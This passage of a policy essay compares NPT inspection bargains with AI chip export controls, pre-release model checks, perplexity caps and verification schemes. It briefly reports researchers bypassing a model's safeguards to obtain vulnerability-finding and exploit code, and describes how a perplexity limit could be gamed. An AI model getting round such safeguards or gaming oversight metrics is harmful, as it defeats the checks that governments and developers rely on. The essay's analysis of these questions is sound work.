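Stafford and Trager also found that a deal can hold even if the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing. The laggard may still comply because secret research costs money, might cause an accident that exposes it, and may not be worth it if transformative AI is a long way off. Such a deal would provide access, as Article IV does, without the inspection that Article III requires. The result holds only for some values of the model's assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones.

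Some proponents of trading AI access for inspection use the NPT as their case study and argue that the offer of civil technology was essential to persuading states to accept the treaty. Evidence from Italy and South Korea suggests instead that suppliers got their way several years later, by threatening to withhold fuel and reactors.

O'Keefe relies much more on inspection. All members, including the United States, would regulate "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, so his plan has no exempt class like the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. He doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their companies directly, so outside experts would examine how well each government applied the common standards. Members would also assess each other, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Governments could find frontier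 AI developers by monitoring the companies that provide the most compute. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and models.

O'Keefe warns that a country could take benefits such as chips or model weights and then leave the agreement, so the help has to be generous but hard to keep after leaving. Some of the forms he lists are easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can cut off subsidised access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back cash or a copied file. He also assumes that most developers are private companies and that governments will regulate them in good faith. He expects this to be harder if governments start building frontier AI for their own security.

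In Baker's proposal, the only thing a country gets in exchange for accepting inspection is that other countries accept it too. One of his examples is a rule that developers must stop training a model once its ability to attack computers reaches a set level. Mechanisms on the chips would show whether a developer had complied, ideally without revealing its data or software. Inspectors would check that nobody had moved chips to undeclared places or tampered with them. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of these inspections would be similar to or lower than that of nuclear safeguards.

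The chip mechanisms still needed a good deal of research when Baker wrote. He recommended starting with a limited system and expanding it later, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones. The IAEA's history supports this, since its inspections began with one small Japanese reactor.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that sharing benefits gives states a reason to join. One of its two examples is the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy, which is a poor example for the NPT because India gets that help without having joined the treaty. The paper is stronger on secrecy. The United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it was concerned about proprietary information, much as West German companies had been in the 1960s.

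The CNAS proposal is closer to what Washington does. It also recommends giving other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing capacity. In the 1950s, Washington had a similar worry about other countries building their own reactors.

### What buyers of American chips have to accept

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which divided countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a few close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips at all. Most countries were in between.

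The rule also covered model weights, initially those of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the middle group of countries, only companies headquartered in the closest allies could store such weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

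A data-centre company could also apply to become a "validated end-user", which let it build in approved places without a separate licence for each purchase. American export regulations require validated end-users to accept on-site reviews by US officials. This part of the system therefore exchanged access for inspection, although the inspectors came from the supplying country rather than an international body. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

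US policy since then has depended more on the buyer. From 2022, the default was to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has considered applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, if the chips were already on sale in the United States, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The chips must first go to the United States for laboratory tests, and a 25 per cent tariff applies there, according to Covington (2026), another law firm.

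Applicants must also provide certifications. But the tests take place before delivery, so they cannot show what a Chinese company later does with the chip. Washington mainly gets money from this trade, plus some promises about how the chips will be used.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department was drafting a rule that would have made inspection a more explicit condition of access to AI chips. Companies would need American permission for nearly all AI chip exports, to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* described the draft as much stricter than the diffusion rule.

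According to the trade publication Capacity, the draft would give an order of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a fairly simple review. A buyer that wanted a larger cluster would need clearance before applying for a licence, and might have to disclose its business model in detail and let American officials visit its data centres. Bloomberg reported that the department might change the draft substantially or drop it.

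Some critics think Washington asks too little for its technology. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use its programme for promoting AI exports for economic statecraft, rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

### The Gulf approvals

The sales to the Gulf show how much of such a trade can stay hidden. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy advanced American chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is 35 times the limit for the simple review proposed in the March draft.

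The US Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain on the condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, would monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

The buyers offered investment as well as compliance. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington, pointed to his country's investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. West Germany and Japan had paid for their reactors and fuel, but nobody expected them to finance the American nuclear industry as well.

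It is unclear whether American officials can enter the data centres. Companies can report by sending information to Washington, and officials can monitor compliance by reading those reports, without a visit. The department did not publish the detailed conditions with its announcement, and the Middle East Institute, which called them a "vague mandate", has urged it to do so. By contrast, Japan's 1977 agreement with the IAEA is public, and it sets how much notice inspectors must give and how many days they may spend in a plant.

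### Control over the models

Washington has also begun to check American models before their release. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued on 2 June, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for these checks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Rules protect the developer's secrets during this access. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

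Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers tested the filter. The controls on both models had ended by 30 June, and Fable returned to users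 worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and compute for government tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic and its own government thus traded inspection for access. Foreign customers had no part in the trade, although they had lost access too. Mythos went first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access with the government.

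OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had a similar experience that month. It planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The centre often criticises Trump, but the term "de facto licensing system" fits what happened. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

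The framework was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished it that month but had not released it by 10 September. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* said outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. An allied government that wants to test an American model itself therefore can't be sure the developer is free to allow it.

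The legal basis for the order against Anthropic is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival might collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But under its own rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release. If a court accepted this objection, Washington would have stronger legal authority over chips than over the use of models.

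China also restricts exports of AI technology, but through ordinary export licences that include no offer of supply in return for inspection. In August 2020 its government added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, to its catalogue of controlled exports. A Chinese company needs a licence to transfer a restricted technology abroad, although Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. The American order, by contrast, cut off use of a model that had never left Anthropic's control.

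### Which arrangements resemble Article III?

The validated end-user system, the Gulf approvals and the March draft resemble the American agreements of the 1950s under Atoms for Peace, in that the supplier sets conditions on what it sells and checks compliance itself. An Emirati company that bought only Chinese chips would have no duties under the Gulf approvals, just as home-grown nuclear programmes were not covered by the Agency's rules before the NPT. Unlike the AI arrangements, the early nuclear agreements openly gave American inspectors a right of access.

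The sale of H200s to China is less like safeguards, because the laboratory tests end before the buyer receives the chips. The American framework for models includes regular checks, but a government carries them out on companies in its own country. That is closer to self-inspection than Euratom's safeguards were, which Soviet diplomats criticized as "self-inspection" even though the inspectors came from six countries.

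No AI agreement in force resembles Article III. No state has promised to open all its civilian AI work to international inspectors, regardless of who made the chips. O'Keefe's plan comes closest, because its members would have to meet the common standards even if they had built everything themselves. Unlike Article III, however, it would cover only frontier systems and would also apply to the United States.

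## Do the states that host AI developers face a comparable bargain?

Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. An AI agreement would have to inspect the states that host the most capable models, which belong to a few developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Inspectors in Italy could confirm that nobody there was training a stronger model than OpenAI's, but they would learn nothing about OpenAI.

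So the United States and China would have to open their own industries to inspection, as West Germany and Japan did, but without the same motive. West Germany and Japan wanted fuel and reactors from abroad, whereas the United States and China already have leading AI developers, and the main thing each could gain from inspection is the other's restraint.

That makes an AI agreement between them more like the Soviet-American arms treaties than like the NPT. Wasil and colleagues describe how START I let each side inspect at short notice and station inspectors around the clock at certain sites to check every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Neither side got any technology in return. Such an arrangement lasts only while both governments want it. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western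 support for Ukraine.

The United States and China have barely begun to negotiate over AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Within a week, President Trump had turned down calls for further cooperation, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

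Germany, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Italy are in a different position. They have strong industries but no leading AI developer, and they depend on foreign models much as West Germany depended on American uranium. Their choice is closer to the one that Bonn and Tokyo faced in 1967. The conditions that made the nuclear bargain possible hold for the two groups to different degrees:

| Condition | United States and China | Industrial states without a leading developer |
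|---|---|---|
| Others control something they need | Unmet: both have leading developers | Met for chips, unmet for many uses of models |
| Inspectors have something to count | Met for chips, unmet for capability | The same |
| Inspectors can work without learning secrets | Unknown: the methods are largely untested | Met for most data centres |
| Exemptions are tolerable | Unmet if the leaders are exempt, unknown for military AI | Unknown |
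| An existing body can do the first checks | Unmet: neither would trust the other's | Met in the EU and Britain, unknown elsewhere |
| Holding out can win better terms | Met: no agreement works without both | Met for makers of chips and chip machinery, doubtful for the rest |

### Is there anything scarce to offer?

Italy ratified the NPT because it could not easily replace its uranium suppliers. In AI, the nearest equivalents to uranium supplies are advanced chips and access to the newest American models. Foreign customers lost that access overnight when Anthropic shut off Fable in June 2026.

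But those customers had an alternative. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep them. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the top open-weight model on one independent index. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models. The nuclear equivalent would have been one exporter in 1975 giving away an unlimited supply of uranium without asking for safeguards.

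This weakens the American offer but does not destroy it. A few months' delay can matter a great deal in defending computer networks, because an attacker with a newer model may find the weak points first. Running a large model for a whole economy takes a lot of chips, which suppliers can still refuse to sell. A country that relies on open weights can keep the models already released, but it depends on a Chinese company's decision to publish the next one. Washington would have little to trade except chips if the gap between open and closed models shrank to weeks, while a gap of years would put the industrial states much closer to the position Italy was in.

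I doubt China would accept inspection in exchange for American chips. Chinese companies want the chips, as the H200 sales show. But China would be giving access to its most valuable laboratories in return for supplies that a rival could cut off, and it is building its own chip industry to avoid that dependence. Mutual restraint remains the more plausible trade.

### What could inspectors count?

Inspectors can measure plutonium by weight, and an operator cannot make a given amount weigh less. Chips are also countable, and few factories make the advanced ones. But a count of chips shows only how much computing a country could do, not what it is using them for. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls as training methods improve, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

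In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the models themselves. Developers first train a model to predict text piece by piece. To test it, they show it *N* pieces of text it has not seen and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

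A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers often use the logarithm of this score, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. All three authors work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

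On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and perplexity would help to measure progress. Unlike Article III, the proposal did not name an inspector to check compliance. It also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

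Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for doing well.

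Good evidence supports his point about reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. An inspector who looked only at loss would have judged the two models equally capable.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). By that estimate, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models.

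The other difficulty is cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero and so have infinite perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They expect that auditors would catch it but might miss subtler tricks. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

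They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies. It would have to build one because OpenAI's published scores come from a test on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into pieces in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

Even a perfect test would measure only the models that developers handed over. Inspectors similarly accounted for all of Iraq's declared nuclear fuel while Iraq ran a secret weapons program. A secret training run would still need thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to count chips as well as test models.

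The slowness of treaties may be a bigger problem than the choice of measure. The superpowers settled Article III in January 1968, but the agreement that let the Agency's inspectors into West Germany took effect only in February 1977. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not change in those nine years, but an AI limit could be out of date before parliaments voted on it, so some technical body would need the power to change it. Governments are reluctant to hand over that power. The model agreement, for example, still contains the ceilings on inspection that they agreed in 1971.

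### Can inspectors work without learning secrets?

The Karlsruhe scientists' strategic points worked because the amount of plutonium leaving a plant was not a trade secret. In AI, the measurement itself can be valuable to a competitor. Pachocki acknowledged this when he published OpenAI's scores, writing that they give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Checking the scores would reveal more, since Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the training algorithms and examine the data, which is comparable to letting nuclear inspectors see inside the centrifuge casing.

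In 2026 METR tried something close to an inspection of Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 140 person-days. That is more than half of what the Agency is allowed to use in a year for routine inspection of the fuel factory in the earlier example.

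They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

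The arrangement had some strengths. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether important findings depended on them, and it could disagree with the company in public. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The IAEA also publishes conclusions and keeps the details confidential.

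The IAEA, however, can show its Board the details when necessary. METR's readers had to trust its findings without seeing the underlying evidence, and METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it. A Chinese official would have about as little reason to rely on METR's findings as Gromyko had to rely on Euratom's. A company that hides evidence from its American competitors is also very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

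The danger of theft also gives a company good reason to limit inspectors' access while it is still working to secure its model weights. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Some researchers want to let inspectors check a training run without seeing the model. Baker builds on a scheme by Yonadav Shavit, which in outline works like this:

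1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. Computers that both sides trust repeat short stretches of the recorded run. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is genuine for those stretches.

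The inspectors would learn whether the developer had followed a rule, such as one on the amount of computing used, without taking away code or weights. This applies the idea behind strategic points to a calculation instead of a chemical plant.

By 2025 researchers had added other layers to this scheme, such as separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and protected channels for whistleblowers, but some of the devices did not exist yet. Both governments would also have to trust the hardware. China would worry that American chips reported more than they should, while the United States would worry that Chinese chips left out information they were supposed to report.

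Baker is fairly optimistic that states would accept AI inspections, because governments have already disclosed more sensitive information. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. I think the comparison holds for the locations of data centres but is weaker for training methods, because revealing those could help a rival build better AI, whereas knowing where a missile is does not help anyone build a better missile.

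The industrial states have less to fear from inspection. A German data centre that rents out chips must protect its customers' files, but it probably does not contain a leading developer's training methods.

### Who would be exempt?

An AI agreement that exempted the leading AI states, as the NPT exempts nuclear-weapon states, would leave out most of what it was meant to control. A treaty can instead subject all its members to inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can go to any of the 193 member states, as Wasil and colleagues note. But those states had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, and no government is offering to give up AI.

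The United States and China would probably ask for an exemption for military systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's proposal, acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Article III has a military exemption too, since it covers only peaceful activities and leaves out submarine fuel, but the exemption would be much wider for AI than for uranium. The same model can write office software and search an enemy's network for weaknesses, and copying it from a civilian computer to a military one might take minutes.

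No one knows whether the industrial states would accept this. They might like a common limit on capability better than their predecessors liked Article III, because it would bind the leaders first and let everyone else catch up. That would answer the old complaint about being permanently held to second-class status. It would also give the United States a reason to refuse if it wants to keep its lead.

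The leaders might lose less than it seems. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods during a cap and use them all as soon as it was lifted. The industrial states would then catch up with the models in use but not with the knowledge in the laboratories.

### Who would do the first checks?

Fisher proposed that local inspectors keep the books under Euratom and the Agency audit them. Europe could offer something similar for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. However, most of the leading developers are outside Europe.

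In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. China's regulators already assess public chatbots, but largely for the content of their answers. Either country could turn these arrangements into a proper system of records, but neither would accept the other's records without an independent check. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, The Decoder reports, but no government has set one up.

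### Who could withhold ratification?

The NPT worked for more than twenty years without France and China, which joined in 1992. An AI agreement would not last a year without both the United States and China, so each could hold out for almost any terms. An American president would need two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The president could make an executive agreement instead, but a successor could drop it. In China, the party leadership would decide.

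West Germany had bargaining power because it was the country Moscow most wanted to inspect, but nobody is as worried about German data centres today. Among the industrial states, those that supply the chip industry now have most of the power to hold out. Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory largely from South Korea. Inspectors who wanted to count chips would have to start with the factories' production records, so if South Korea or Taiwan refused, the initial count would be incomplete.

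Beijing would also not let Taiwan sign as a state, a problem similar to West Germany's dispute over East Germany. Taiwan could still be inspected, since the IAEA has inspected its nuclear plants for decades without treating it as a state. Italy lacks Taiwan's hold over the chip supply, so if it delayed ratification for six years, as it did with the NPT, the others could probably go ahead without it.
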